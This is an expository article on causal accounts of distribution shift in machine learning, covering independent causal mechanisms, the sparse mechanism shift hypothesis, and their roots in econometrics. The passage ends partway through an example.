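# Causal accounts of distribution shift: why shifts may change only a few mechanisms, and what follows for generalisation

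## What are a distribution shift and a causal mechanism?

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it receives in use. For example, a hospital may apply a diagnostic model to patients unlike those in the training records. Models often fail in such cases, even after scoring almost perfectly in testing. Causal accounts of distribution shift treat a dataset as the output of separate processes, called causal mechanisms, each of which sets one variable given its direct causes. A shift is then a change in one or more mechanisms, and what a model has learned about the others remains true. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) sets out an influential version of this account for machine learning, building on older work on causation in economics and computer science.

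### One distribution for training and testing

Supervised learning looks for a function f that predicts a target Y from inputs X, using examples that contain both. The standard theory, which Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, review, assumes that all examples, past and future, come independently from one fixed distribution P(X, Y). The usual abbreviation is i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". The learner's aim is a low risk, which is the average loss over that distribution:

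R(f) = E[loss(Y, f(X))], where (X, Y) follows P.

Because P is unknown, the learner minimises the average loss on its m training examples instead. The theory shows that, with high probability, the risk exceeds the training error by at most a term that shrinks as m grows and is larger for function classes flexible enough to fit many different labellings. This guarantee applies only to future examples drawn from P.

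Benchmark builders usually ensure that training and test data follow the same distribution by pooling their examples, shuffling them and splitting them in two. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a well-known example. The NIST collection of handwritten digits came from different writers working under different conditions, and the makers of the MNIST dataset shuffled it so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. A good score on shuffled data is evidence of how a model will perform on more data of the same kind, but it can hide failures on different data. For example, if most training pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert, a classifier can reach a low error by recognising the landscape, and it will then fail on a cow on a sandy beach.

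*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a real startup that was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. The startup had samples from patients but could not easily get them from healthy men, so it used blood from university students as controls. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else unrelated to the disease. Sick and healthy people taking the test in practice would not differ in most of these ways.

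### Why some assumption about the change is unavoidable

No learner can cope with every possible shift. The same textbook gives a short argument. Train a classifier to tell cats (Y = 1) from dogs (Y = 0), and suppose that the two labels then swap while the photographs stay as they were:

P_test(X) = P_train(X), but P_test(Y = 1 | X) = 1 − P_train(Y = 1 | X).

A learner that receives new photographs without labels gets the same data it would have got if nothing had changed. It cannot tell the two cases apart, and no classifier is right in both. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) make the general point that the task is possible only under assumptions about what the old and new distributions have in common.

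Swapped labels are a contrived case, but milder changes can also make a learner fail. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that assuming a fixed relation P(Y|X) does not rule out such failures. Their example uses evenly spaced points on the line from 0 to 1. Every second point belongs to the training data and has label 0, while the points in between belong to the test data and have label 1. One labelling rule covers both sets, and if the spacing is fine, any stretch of the line holds nearly the same share of each. The learner can choose only thresholds, which label everything below some cut-off 1 and everything above it 0. One threshold fits the training data perfectly and another fits the test data perfectly, but the one that fits the training data gets almost all the test data wrong.

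Ben-David and colleagues note that their result still holds if the training distribution gives each missing test point a very small probability rather than zero. Their theorems apply to any algorithm that has no labelled examples from the new distribution. A fixed P(Y|X) with similar inputs does not guarantee success, and neither does a fixed P(Y|X) with a simple rule that is accurate on both distributions. Success therefore depends heavily on which assumption is chosen, and the grounds for that choice must come from outside the training sample.

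### Environments and types of shift

An environment is one setting, such as a place, a period, a hospital or an experiment, whose data come from a single distribution. Data from different environments cover the same variables under different conditions. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine cow pictures from two countries, where 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% from the other show green pasture. Keeping the two sets separate reveals that the link between cows and grass varies, which pooling them would hide.

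Any joint distribution of inputs and target splits into a marginal and a conditional in two ways,

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y),

and the common names for shifts record which piece moves.

- **Covariate shift:** P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. ("Covariates" is a statistician's word for the inputs.) The example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) is a vision model that learned from daytime images and goes into use at night. Brightness and contrast change, while a pedestrian is still a pedestrian.
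- **Label shift:** P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia detector whose training data, from an ordinary year, contain 0.1% positive cases. In January the detector suddenly flags 5% of patients. More people are ill, but the illness looks the same on an X-ray.
- **Y|X shift:** the relation between X and Y itself changes. Many authors call this concept shift. Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so a translation system faces the same input everywhere and a different right answer from place to place.

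These types overlap, because label shift usually changes P(Y|X) as well, by Bayes' rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of people with pneumonia cough and 10% of people without it do. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with a cough has a 0.9% chance of having it. When 5% have it, that chance is 32%, although pneumonia still affects the body in the same way. The types describe which terms in a formula changed, but explaining why those terms changed and others didn't requires an account of how the data arise.

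### Causal graphs, structural equations and factorisations

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The variables with arrows into X_i are its parents. The usual theory allows no loops, so that no variable is its own indirect cause. A structural causal model adds an equation for every node:

X_i := f_i(parents of X_i, U_i).

Here f_i is a fixed function and U_i is a noise term that stands for everything outside the model that affects X_i. The sign ":=" means assignment. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen stress that, unlike an ordinary equality, such an equation must not be rearranged to solve for the cause, because the right-hand side produces the left. To generate one data point, we draw all the noise terms and then compute the variables, causes before effects. Repeating this many times yields a joint distribution. The function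 and the noise together determine the conditional distribution P(X_i | parents of X_i), which is the causal mechanism of X_i.

If the noise terms are independent of one another, the joint distribution is the product of the mechanisms:

P(X_1, …, X_n) = P(X_1 | parents of X_1) × … × P(X_n | parents of X_n).

This causal factorisation is one of many ways to factorise the joint distribution. The chain rule of probability works with the variables in any order, conditioning each on all those before it. There are n! orders for n variables, so six for three, and every order gives the same joint distribution. The orders that put causes before effects all reduce to the causal factorisation because, given its parents, a variable is independent of everything else earlier in the order. An order that puts an effect before its cause yields factors that are mathematically correct but don't describe any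 process in the world.

A single dataset is often not enough to determine which factorisation is causal. Schölkopf and colleagues repeat an old example in which the frequency of storks predicts human birth rates in Europe reasonably well. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both. All three causal graphs can produce the same joint distribution of storks and births, and their predictions differ only when something changes.

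### Altitude and temperature

Schölkopf and colleagues show this with weather stations, each of which has an altitude A and an average annual temperature T. Higher altitude lowers the temperature, but temperature does not affect altitude, so the causal graph is A → T and the causal factorisation is P(A) P(T|A). P(A) differs between Austria and Switzerland because their stations stand at different heights. P(T|A) stays nearly the same because the same physics sets the temperature at a given height in both countries. In the reverse factorisation, P(T) P(A|T), neither factor is stable in this way.

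The original example contains no measurements, but a few invented figures can show the arithmetic. In this version, each station is either high or low and either cold or warm.

| Probability that a station is | Austria | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| high | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| cold, if it is high | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| cold, if it is low | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| cold | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| high, if it is cold | 0.66 | 0.87 |
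| high, if it is warm | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The top half of the table gives the causal factorisation and the bottom half gives the reverse one. Either half can be calculated from the other. Between the two countries, one number changes in the top half and all three change in the bottom half. By Bayes' rule, P(A|T) = P(T|A) P(A) / P(T), so P(A|T) changes with the distribution of altitudes, P(A), even though P(T|A) stays the same. A forecaster can therefore use the Austrian rule for predicting temperature from altitude in Switzerland, but the Austrian rule for predicting altitude from temperature will mistake too many high Swiss stations for low ones.

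The mechanism that produces the effect can also be the factor that changes. If the climate warms while the stations stay where they are, P(T|A) changes but P(A) stays the same. Again, only one causal factor changes, while in general both factors in the reverse direction, P(T) and P(A|T), change.

### Interventions

In causal terms, the move from Austria to Switzerland is an intervention, a change to one or more mechanisms that leaves the other structural equations unchanged. Schölkopf and colleagues also count unintended changes as interventions, such as tastes that drift over time or a mismatch between a carefully controlled training set and the conditions in which a model is used. The model's user often does not know which mechanism has changed.

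A hard intervention, written do(X_i := x), fixes the value of a variable X_i by replacing its function f_i with the constant x. This removes the arrows into X_i. In the causal factorisation, the factor for X_i drops out, the value x goes into the factors for the effects of X_i, and all other factors stay the same. Setting a variable to a value is different from observing that value. For example, heating every weather station to 20°C would be a hard intervention on temperature. A thermometer reading of 20°C would then carry no information about altitude, whereas a station that is naturally that warm is probably at low altitude.

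Schölkopf and von Kügelgen make the same point with two genes that correlate equally strongly with some trait, and so are equally useful for predicting it from passive observation. Knocking out the first gene changes the trait because that gene is one of its causes, but knocking out the second does not, because it only shares a cause with the trait.

A soft intervention changes a variable's function or noise, and therefore its conditional distribution, without fixing the variable to one value. The different spread of altitudes in Switzerland is a soft intervention on A.

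### Hidden common causes

Independent noise terms are a strong requirement. They rule out any unrecorded variable that affects two of the recorded ones, which is a hidden common cause, or confounder. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, trace what such a variable does to the types of shift. Let U affect both X and Y, let X affect Y, and let nobody record U. Then

P(X) = Σ_u P(u) P(X|u) and P(Y|X) = Σ_u P(u|X) P(Y|X, u).

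Suppose that only P(U) differs between two environments. Both sums generally change, the second because P(u|X) depends on P(u). P(Y) and P(X|Y) generally change too. In the recorded data, the inputs, the labels and the relation between them all appear to shift at once, although only one mechanism has changed. P(X, Y | U) stays fixed, but nobody can check or use it directly without access to U.

Reddy and colleagues illustrate the problem with simulated data in which the average of U differs between environments. Y rises with X within every environment, but the regression line of Y on X over the pooled data slopes downwards.

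The number of changes an observer finds thus depends on which variables were recorded. Schölkopf and colleagues hold that every shift between real distributions comes from a change in at least one mechanism. They add the principle that mechanisms neither influence nor carry information about one another, and the hypothesis that a small shift usually leaves some of them unchanged. The remaining questions are how many mechanisms a shift changes and which parts of a model can therefore be kept.

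## Why think that causal mechanisms are independent of one another?

The causal factorisation splits a joint distribution into mechanisms, but it doesn't rule out those mechanisms changing together. Any P(A) combined with any P(T|A) gives a valid joint distribution of altitude A and temperature T, and so does any P(T) combined with any P(A|T). We need a further claim about the world to expect the causal mechanisms to be more stable under a shift than the factors of a non-causal factorisation. The independent causal mechanisms (ICM) principle is such a claim. In Schölkopf and colleagues' version, the process that generates a system's variables consists of autonomous causal mechanisms that neither influence nor inform one another.

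### Influence and information

The principle has two readings, which apply to any two different variables X_i and X_j.

- **Influence:** changing P(X_i | parents of X_i) does not change P(X_j | parents of X_j).
- **Information:** knowing P(X_i | parents of X_i) gives no information about P(X_j | parents of X_j).

For the weather stations, the influence reading means that moving stations uphill does not change how air cools with height. The information reading means that knowing the stations' heights does not help us infer how fast air cools as height increases.

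Mechanisms can be independent under one reading but not the other. Suppose a factory fits two ovens with the same faulty model of thermostat. Anyone who learns how one oven responds to its dial also learns how the other responds, so the mechanisms share information. But repairing one thermostat doesn't change the other oven, so neither mechanism influences the other.

Both readings allow the variables themselves to be statistically dependent. In the invented Austrian figures above, high stations are cold far more often than low ones, so altitude and temperature are strongly dependent. The ICM principle instead concerns the relation between the share of high stations (0.30) and the chances of cold at high and low stations (0.90 and 0.20).

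The principle is also broader than the assumption of independent noise terms. *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) treats independent noise as a special case and gives an example in which the mechanism has no noise. Let X lie between 0 and 1, and let Y = f(X) for a strictly increasing function f. The principle requires the distribution of X to be unrelated to the shape of f. When this holds, values of Y tend to concentrate where f is nearly flat, because f maps a wide range of X to a narrow range of Y there. The distribution of Y therefore carries information about the function that recovers X from Y, so the two parts of the reverse factorisation are not independent.

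### Autonomous relations in economics

Economists worked out the influence reading long before machine learning researchers did. *Ragnar Frisch and the Probability Approach* (Bjerkholt and Dupont-Kieffer, 2011) describes a 1930 letter in which Frisch, a Norwegian economist, proposed treating an economy as a set of structural equations, with as many equations as variables. Frisch saw that such equations are hard to recover from data. If observations of three variables must satisfy two linear equations, they lie on the line where the two equations' planes meet. Infinitely many other planes pass through that line, so an equation can fit the data well without being either of the original two. By 1936 Frisch was distinguishing "structural" relations from "confluent" ones, which result from several structural relations acting together.

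Two years later, Frisch applied the point to Jan Tinbergen's statistical study of business cycles, in a memorandum later published as *Autonomy of Economic Relations* (1995). Frisch thought the study was perhaps the most important recent advance in its field, but objected that Tinbergen more or less took for granted that the fitted equations were of the same nature as the relations of economic theory.

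Frisch's student Trygve Haavelmo explained in 1944 why the difference matters, with the example of a car. Tests on a flat, dry road can establish an accurate relation between the position of the gas pedal and the car's top speed. A driver can use that relation to choose a speed, but it may fail as soon as any working part of the car changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics continue to describe each part whatever happens to the others. Haavelmo called a relation more autonomous the wider the class of changes under which it would still hold. He treated autonomy as a matter of degree, since any set of relations might follow from a more basic set that holds under still more changes.

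Economists used the word "autonomy" in different ways. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a record of conference discussions, one speaker said that Frisch meant a feature that stays the same when other things change, while Tjalling Koopmans meant a relation that a modeller could move from one model to another. Qin (2014), in *Inextricability of Autonomy and Confluence in Econometrics*, finds that autonomy and confluence have since disappeared from econometrics textbooks.

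The idea survived in theories of causation. Schölkopf cites the historian of economics Kevin Hoover, who credits Herbert Simon with an invariance criterion, by which the true causal order is the one that stays the same under the right sort of intervention. Schölkopf also points to John Aldrich's history of autonomy, and to Frisch's view that the most basic question about any relation is how autonomous it is. Judea Pearl, whose work underlies much of the modern theory of causal graphs, holds that a mechanism stays the same when outside influences act on other mechanisms. These views all concern whether changing one mechanism changes others. Schölkopf suggests that machine learning researchers made a newer contribution by connecting them to the idea that mechanisms carry no information about one another.

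### Algorithmic independence

The influence reading suggests testing independence by changing one mechanism and checking whether the others change. The information reading needs a measure of what two mechanisms have in common. Ordinary statistical information is defined for random variables, but a mechanism is a single fixed object. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, therefore used Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(s) of a binary string s is the length of the shortest program that prints s on a fixed universal computer. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the record itself.

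The algorithmic mutual information of two strings is the number of bits that we save by compressing them together instead of separately:

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y).

K(x, y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both strings, and the equation holds up to a constant that does not depend on them. Two strings can have a long pattern in common and still share little information, as Janzing and Schölkopf show with an example. If two people write down the same thousand binary digits, we would usually suspect that they conferred. But if the digits are those of π, the match may be a coincidence, because a short program prints them and so the two strings can share only a little information.

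To apply the measure to mechanisms, we write each conditional distribution as a string. Two mechanisms are algorithmically independent if joint compression saves nothing, which happens when no pattern in one helps a program to generate the other. The shortest description of the whole joint distribution then consists of the shortest descriptions of the mechanisms, one after another:

K(P(X_1, …, X_n)) = K(P(X_1 | parents of X_1)) + … + K(P(X_n | parents of X_n)),

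again up to a constant. Janzing and Schölkopf propose as a postulate that a causal graph is acceptable only if its factors satisfy this equation.

In their main example, X is a fair coin with values −1 and 1, and Y follows a normal distribution with mean μ + λX and standard deviation σ. Take μ = 10, λ = 2 and σ = 1, so that Y has one peak near 8 and another near 12. Suppose the three values are unrelated and storing any one number takes 20 bits. In the causal direction, P(X) takes almost no description, while describing P(Y|X) takes all three numbers. The total is 60 bits, and compressing the two factors together does not reduce it.

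In the reverse direction, P(Y) needs the same three numbers, because they fix the position, spacing and width of the peaks. The other factor is an S-shaped curve,

P(X = 1 | Y = y) = ½ [1 + tanh(λ(y − μ)/σ²)],

which takes two numbers, μ and λ/σ². Separate descriptions therefore cost 60 + 40 = 100 bits. But anyone who already has P(Y) can calculate both numbers of the curve, so a joint description costs only 60. The saving of 40 bits counts against the hypothesis that Y causes X. That hypothesis would require a mechanism whose curve happens to cross one half exactly midway between the two peaks of its input. If the position and steepness of the curve had nothing to do with the peaks, Y → X would become plausible, but the distribution of Y for each value of X would then no longer be a normal curve.

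Nobody can carry out this test exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, or even approximate it to any desired precision (*Testing Conditional Independence on Discrete Data using Stochastic Complexity*, 2019). Applied methods use computable measures instead. The definition also gives no reason to believe that real mechanisms are independent. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021), which uses one such measure, minimum description length, still has to assume that independence holds in the true causal direction but not in the reverse direction.

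### The causal de Finetti theorem

Guo, Tóth and colleagues (2022), in *Causal de Finetti*, give a version of the principle in ordinary probability, for data from many environments. They start from exchangeability. A sequence of observations is exchangeable if its probability does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but so are repeated tosses of a single coin whose bias we do not know. Those tosses are not independent for us, because early heads make later heads more likely. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1931 that every infinite exchangeable sequence of binary variables behaves as if a parameter θ were first drawn at random and all the observations were then drawn independently, given θ.

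Guo and colleagues extend the theorem to pairs (X_n, Y_n) by adding one condition for every n:

(Y_1, …, Y_n) is independent of X_{n+1}, given (X_1, …, X_n).

In their example, X is a patient's symptom and Y is the doctor's diagnosis. Once we know a patient's own symptom, learning another patient's symptom does not help us predict the diagnosis. Learning the other patient's symptom and diagnosis together could help, because the pair reveals something about how the doctor decides. If the pairs are exchangeable and satisfy the condition, then

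P(x_1, y_1, …, x_N, y_N) = ∫∫ ∏_n p(y_n | x_n, ψ) p(x_n | θ) dμ(θ) dν(ψ).

Here θ determines how common the symptoms are and ψ determines how the doctor turns symptoms into diagnoses. The two are drawn independently, θ from the probability distribution μ and ψ from ν. Each environment, such as a hospital, has one draw of θ and one of ψ. With more variables, each mechanism has its own independent parameter. The proof covers variables with finitely many values, and Guo and colleagues conjecture that the result also holds for continuous ones.

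Four invented hospitals show what independent parameters look like. In every hospital, doctors diagnose the disease in 10% of patients without the symptom.

| Probability that a patient | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has the symptom | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| receives the diagnosis, given the symptom | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| receives the diagnosis | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
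| has the symptom, given the diagnosis | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The top two rows belong to the causal factorisation, and every combination of their values occurs once. Knowing how common the symptom is in a hospital therefore does not help us predict how its doctors respond to it. The bottom two rows belong to the reverse factorisation, and their values rise together. Guo and colleagues use this asymmetry to find the direction of causation, which generally cannot be identified from a single i.i.d. dataset. In simulations with only two observations per environment, their method's accuracy reached 100% as the number of environments grew into the thousands.

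The added condition is the ICM principle in statistical form, so the theorem shows what follows from the principle, not that real mechanisms obey it. As *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) describes the result, the principle implies that, for exchangeable data, a separate, statistically independent hidden variable governs each mechanism. Guo and colleagues leave open what happens when environments are correlated, as neighbouring hospitals might be. The theorem also allows every parameter to differ between any two environments, so independence alone does not make shifts sparse.

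### Grounds for the principle

The main argument for the principle is that separate mechanisms are usually separate physical things. Janzing and Schölkopf imagine a source that emits values of X and a machine that turns each one into a value of Y. P(X) is a property of the source and P(Y|X) is a property of the machine, and neither depends on which value is passing between them. If the source and the machine resemble each other in detail, something else must connect them, such as an engineer who may have designed both.

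This makes independence a reasonable default for things with no shared history, but does not prove it. Janzing and Schölkopf considered deriving the independence of mechanisms from a more general rule, that similar objects must have a common past. They rejected this as circular because their argument for the rule already assumes that mechanisms are independent. They therefore adopt independence as a first principle.

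Human vision relies on a similar assumption. Schölkopf describes the Beuchet chair, which consists of two separate objects that look like one chair from a single viewpoint. Viewers see a chair because the brain assumes that an object's shape is unrelated to their viewpoint. Vision researchers call this the generic viewpoint assumption. It also helps a moving observer work out an object's shape, since the viewpoint changes while the object stays the same. The assumption is right so often that an illusion like the chair has to be carefully constructed. Virtual reality headsets are designed to break it by tracking the wearer's head and adjusting the scene to match.

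In Schölkopf's third example, from physics, an ordered beam of light strikes an object. The scattered light carries information about the object, but the incoming beam does not. This is why photographs show the past and not the future, although the microscopic laws work equally well in both directions of time. If a system's initial state is algorithmically independent of its dynamics, the complexity of the state cannot decrease over time. Treating complexity as a measure of entropy then gives the second law of thermodynamics. This result supports the principle for systems whose starting conditions have nothing to do with the laws that act on them, but supports it less strongly where people or natural selection can adjust one part of a system to suit another.

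### Mechanisms that share a part

Philosophers usually call the influence reading modularity. Daniel Hausman and James Woodward defended it in 1999, arguing that if each equation in a model describes a distinct mechanism, it must be possible in principle to interfere with one mechanism without disturbing the rest.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright replied that many ordinary machines do not work like this, and gave a car's carburettor as an example. Several of its causal relations, such as how much each of two streams of petrol contributes to the petrol in the chamber, depend on the shape of the same chamber. Engineers design it this way because a separate part for every relation would waste space and material. Nobody can change one of these relations without redesigning the chamber, which changes the others too.

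The disagreement is partly about what kind of change the test involves. Hausman and Woodward's condition concerns hard interventions that set a variable to some value within a suitable range. Every equation except the one for that variable should then continue to hold. A mechanic who blocks one stream of petrol makes this kind of change without altering the shape of the chamber. Cartwright's example concerns changes to the relations themselves.

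Hausman and Woodward's defence covers less than the influence reading needs for distribution shift, because many shifts are soft interventions, not hard ones. If wear slowly changes the shape of the chamber, several conditional distributions will change at once, even though a hard intervention on any one variable would have left those of the other variables unchanged. A modeller who has thought to record the chamber's shape can restore modularity by adding it as a variable that affects all the others. The shift then changes only one mechanism, as with the hidden common causes described earlier. Cartwright's objection therefore counts against the influence reading for a given set of variables, but leaves open whether some better set would satisfy it. It also counts against the information reading, because someone who knows one of these relations can infer something about the chamber and therefore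 about the other relations.

### People who respond to policy

In economics, the best-known objection to stable mechanisms is the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that the equations in economic forecasting models describe how people behave under the policies of the time. People's decisions depend on what they expect a government to do, so a new policy changes the equations used to predict its effects. For example, past data may show that unemployment is low when inflation is high. If a government tries to exploit this by permanently raising inflation, workers and firms come to expect higher prices and build them into wages, and the link with unemployment weakens or disappears.

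In causal terms, the government's rule for setting policy is one mechanism, and the way people respond to economic conditions is another. Changing the rule changes the response, which the influence reading excludes. The information reading also fails, because a country's policy then gives information about how its people behave. Lucas had reported evidence of this in 1973, when he compared 18 countries. Extra spending in the economy raised output noticeably in the United States, where prices were fairly stable, but had no discernible effect in Argentina, where prices were volatile. In the notation of the causal de Finetti theorem, θ and ψ were correlated across environments.

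The usual response is to look for relations that are more autonomous in Haavelmo's sense. If the model includes people's expectations, with the policy rule among their causes, then preferences and technology may stay fixed while the rule changes. One contribution to the *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* describes this possibility in general terms, noting that under a new economic regime the expected value of y for a given x may change although an underlying parameter does not. This response preserves the principle only if such a parameter exists and can be estimated from the data. Expectations are hard to measure, and a model trained only on past policies and outcomes contains only the relation that changes with the policy rule. The same problem arises outside government. If a lender starts to favour applicants who hold several bank accounts, some people will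 open accounts to qualify, and the number of accounts will stop predicting repayment as it did before.

### Systems that evolution or engineers have tuned

In other cases one mechanism matches another because something adjusted it to fit. A thermostat turns up the heating just enough to offset the cold outside. Outdoor temperature then affects indoor temperature in two ways, through the walls and through the heating, and the two effects cancel. Indoor and outdoor temperature are therefore independent in the data, although one causes the other. Janzing and Schölkopf note that such exact cancellations have probability zero if the mechanisms are chosen independently, but engineers design thermostats to produce them.

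The thermostat counts against the information reading, since anyone who knows how quickly the house loses heat can work out how the heating must respond. The influence reading can still hold, because if the owner insulates the walls and leaves the controls alone, the heating follows its old rule and the house becomes too warm. Janzing and Schölkopf would treat the match between walls and heating as a sign of a further causal link, here the engineer who fitted one to the other. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the principle harder to refute, because every apparent exception then counts as evidence of a link missing from the graph.

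Evolution also produces such matches, but it keeps adjusting them. Peppered moths rest on trees and their wings resemble the bark, so the colour of the bark is informative about the genes that set wing colour. When soot from nineteenth-century factories blackened the trees around English cities, the moths already alive did not change. Over the following decades, birds ate more of the pale moths, which had become easy to see, and the dark form became the more common one. The influence reading, on which changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, was a good approximation for a single summer, but over fifty years the change in the bark also changed the moth population.

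## Why would a shift change only a few mechanisms?

The sparse mechanism shift (SMS) hypothesis limits how many mechanisms can differ between two environments, which the ICM principle does not. Schölkopf and colleagues state it for the causal factorisation: "Small distribution changes tend to manifest themselves in a sparse or local way" and "should usually not affect all factors simultaneously".

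The claim covers only "small" changes, so it does not apply to two environments that differ greatly. The words "tend" and "usually" allow exceptions, so a single shift that changed every mechanism would not refute it.

### Weak and strong forms

The claim that a shift changes "some but not all" mechanisms could mean that at least one stays the same or, much more strongly, that only a few change. If a shift changes nine mechanisms out of ten, the weaker claim holds, but a model would still have to relearn almost everything. In a system of two variables, the two claims are equivalent because "some but not all" can only mean one mechanism.

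Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, introduce the hypothesis in its strong form, as the claim that a small number of mechanisms change. Their formal assumption is the weak form. If a system has d mechanisms and I_e is the set of those that differ between environment e and a common baseline, then

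0 < |I_e| < d.

*Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* also uses the weak form. Whether a shift satisfies it depends on the baseline. Suppose that a system has five mechanisms and that, relative to a common baseline, one environment changes mechanisms 1, 2 and 3, and another changes 3, 4 and 5. Each environment satisfies the weak form relative to that baseline, yet all five mechanisms may differ between the two environments.

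Other versions give each mechanism a probability of changing. For their results about large numbers of environments, Perry and colleagues require only that this probability be bounded away from 0 and 1, so 0.99 would be acceptable. This is enough to infer causal directions from shifts, because each mechanism then changes between some pairs of environments and stays fixed between others. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth, 2026) assumes that mechanisms change independently and that each differs between two environments with a probability above 0 and below 0.5.

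Garg, Stettler and colleagues (2026) go further towards the strong form in *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains*. They give each mechanism its own probability of changing in a new environment, drawn from a Beta(1, 9) prior with a mean of 0.1. Under this prior, a given mechanism has only a 0.2% chance of changing in more than half of new environments.

| Version | Condition on the mechanisms | Number that change, out of ten |
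|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues, fixed count | some change, but not all | one to nine |
| Perry and colleagues, probabilities | each probability stays clear of 0 and 1 | any average above zero and below ten |
| Nanavati and colleagues | each probability is between 0 and 0.5 | fewer than five on average |
| Garg and colleagues | each probability comes from Beta(1, 9) | one on average |

None of these figures was estimated from data. Garg and colleagues, for example, chose the average of 0.1 in advance and used it in all their experiments.

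### How large a change counts

If any difference counts as a change, almost any two real environments will differ in every mechanism. Even in the weather-station example, Schölkopf and colleagues say only that the relation between altitude and temperature is close to invariant across the two countries. Garg and colleagues therefore restate the hypothesis for finite samples as the claim that interventions with non-negligible effects are sparse.

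Garg and colleagues measure how much a mechanism has changed with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another. A mechanism counts as changed only if the divergence between its old and new versions reaches a threshold for every combination of its parents' values. Their experiments use an approximation to this rule with a threshold of 0.1. By the exact formula, for a medical test that detects 90% of cases to count as changed, its detection rate would have to fall to about 72% and its false-positive rate would have to move by a similar amount, for instance from 20% to 41%. When they removed the threshold, their model often explained random fluctuations as extra interventions.

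The number of changed mechanisms depends partly on the analyst's threshold. If the analyst uses significance tests instead, it depends on the sample size. A fall in the detection rate from 90% to 89% would be invisible in two samples of 100 patients but obvious in two samples of 100,000. Perry and colleagues see this as an advantage because a method that relies on sparse shifts can still work when every mechanism changes, if only a few of the changes are large enough to detect.

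### Independence alone does not make shifts sparse

Schölkopf and colleagues call the SMS hypothesis a consequence of the ICM principle in their introduction, but when they state it formally they say only that it is consistent with the principle. The more cautious description is correct. If mechanisms do not influence one another, a change to one will not spread to the rest, so only the mechanisms that something acts on directly will change, but those may be all of them.

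*Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2024) lists sparse shifts and independent mechanisms as separate assumptions. If two mechanisms differed between every pair of environments, they would trivially satisfy independence, because learning that one had changed would tell us nothing new about the other.

If a system has ten mechanisms that change independently and with equal probability, whether a shift changes only a few of them depends heavily on that probability.

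| Probability that each mechanism changes | Average number that change | Chance that at most two change | Chance that all ten change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 93% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 9 | under 0.0001% | 35% |

The mechanisms are equally independent in all three rows. The 93% figure includes cases in which nothing changes, and it falls to 89% without them. For any single new environment, Garg and colleagues' prior matches the top row.

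Independence makes the weak form likely, meaning that at least one mechanism stays the same. If each of ten mechanisms has a 50% chance of changing, all ten change in only about one in a thousand shifts. The strong form, that only a few mechanisms change, also requires each mechanism to have a low probability of changing, and that has to come from some other fact about the world.

### Few actions with a narrow reach

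The explanation usually proposed is that shifts come from actions, and that one action can change only a few things. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu et al., 2019) argues that agents generally find it difficult to influence many underlying variables at a time. In its example, rain causes people to open umbrellas. A change in the weather alters how often it rains but not how people respond to rain, and opening an umbrella does not affect the weather.

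Bengio and colleagues propose that shifts change only a few mechanisms and that a learner can exploit this, but they do not test whether shifts are limited in this way. The assumption is most plausible for deliberate experiments. Nanavati and colleagues defend their own assumption by noting that interventions in biology usually target one feature at a time.

The argument is weaker when many actions separate two environments. Suppose that every month something changes one of ten mechanisms, chosen at random. Only one mechanism differs after a month, but after a year about seven will have changed at least once. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore have good reason to restrict the hypothesis to small changes. The argument also gives little support to the assumption that shifts between countries are sparse, which Garg and colleagues make in analysing an international survey of values, because countries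 have had centuries to diverge.

The argument also requires each action to change only a few mechanisms. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) discusses a shop where the decision to buy a laptop influences the decision to buy a laptop rucksack. An advertisement for laptops probably changes how many people buy a laptop, without changing how likely a laptop buyer is to want a rucksack. An advertisement for rucksacks probably does the reverse. But the shop could also advertise the two together at a reduced price, and that one action would change both mechanisms.

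Janzing and Garrido Mejia call an action elementary if it is simple in a sense they leave partly open, and they assume that every elementary action changes at most one mechanism. Their main illustration is a real experiment in which a child places a ball on a sloping track. The ball rolls down, and two light barriers measure its speed on the flat section at the bottom. The starting position X is the cause and the speed Y is the effect.

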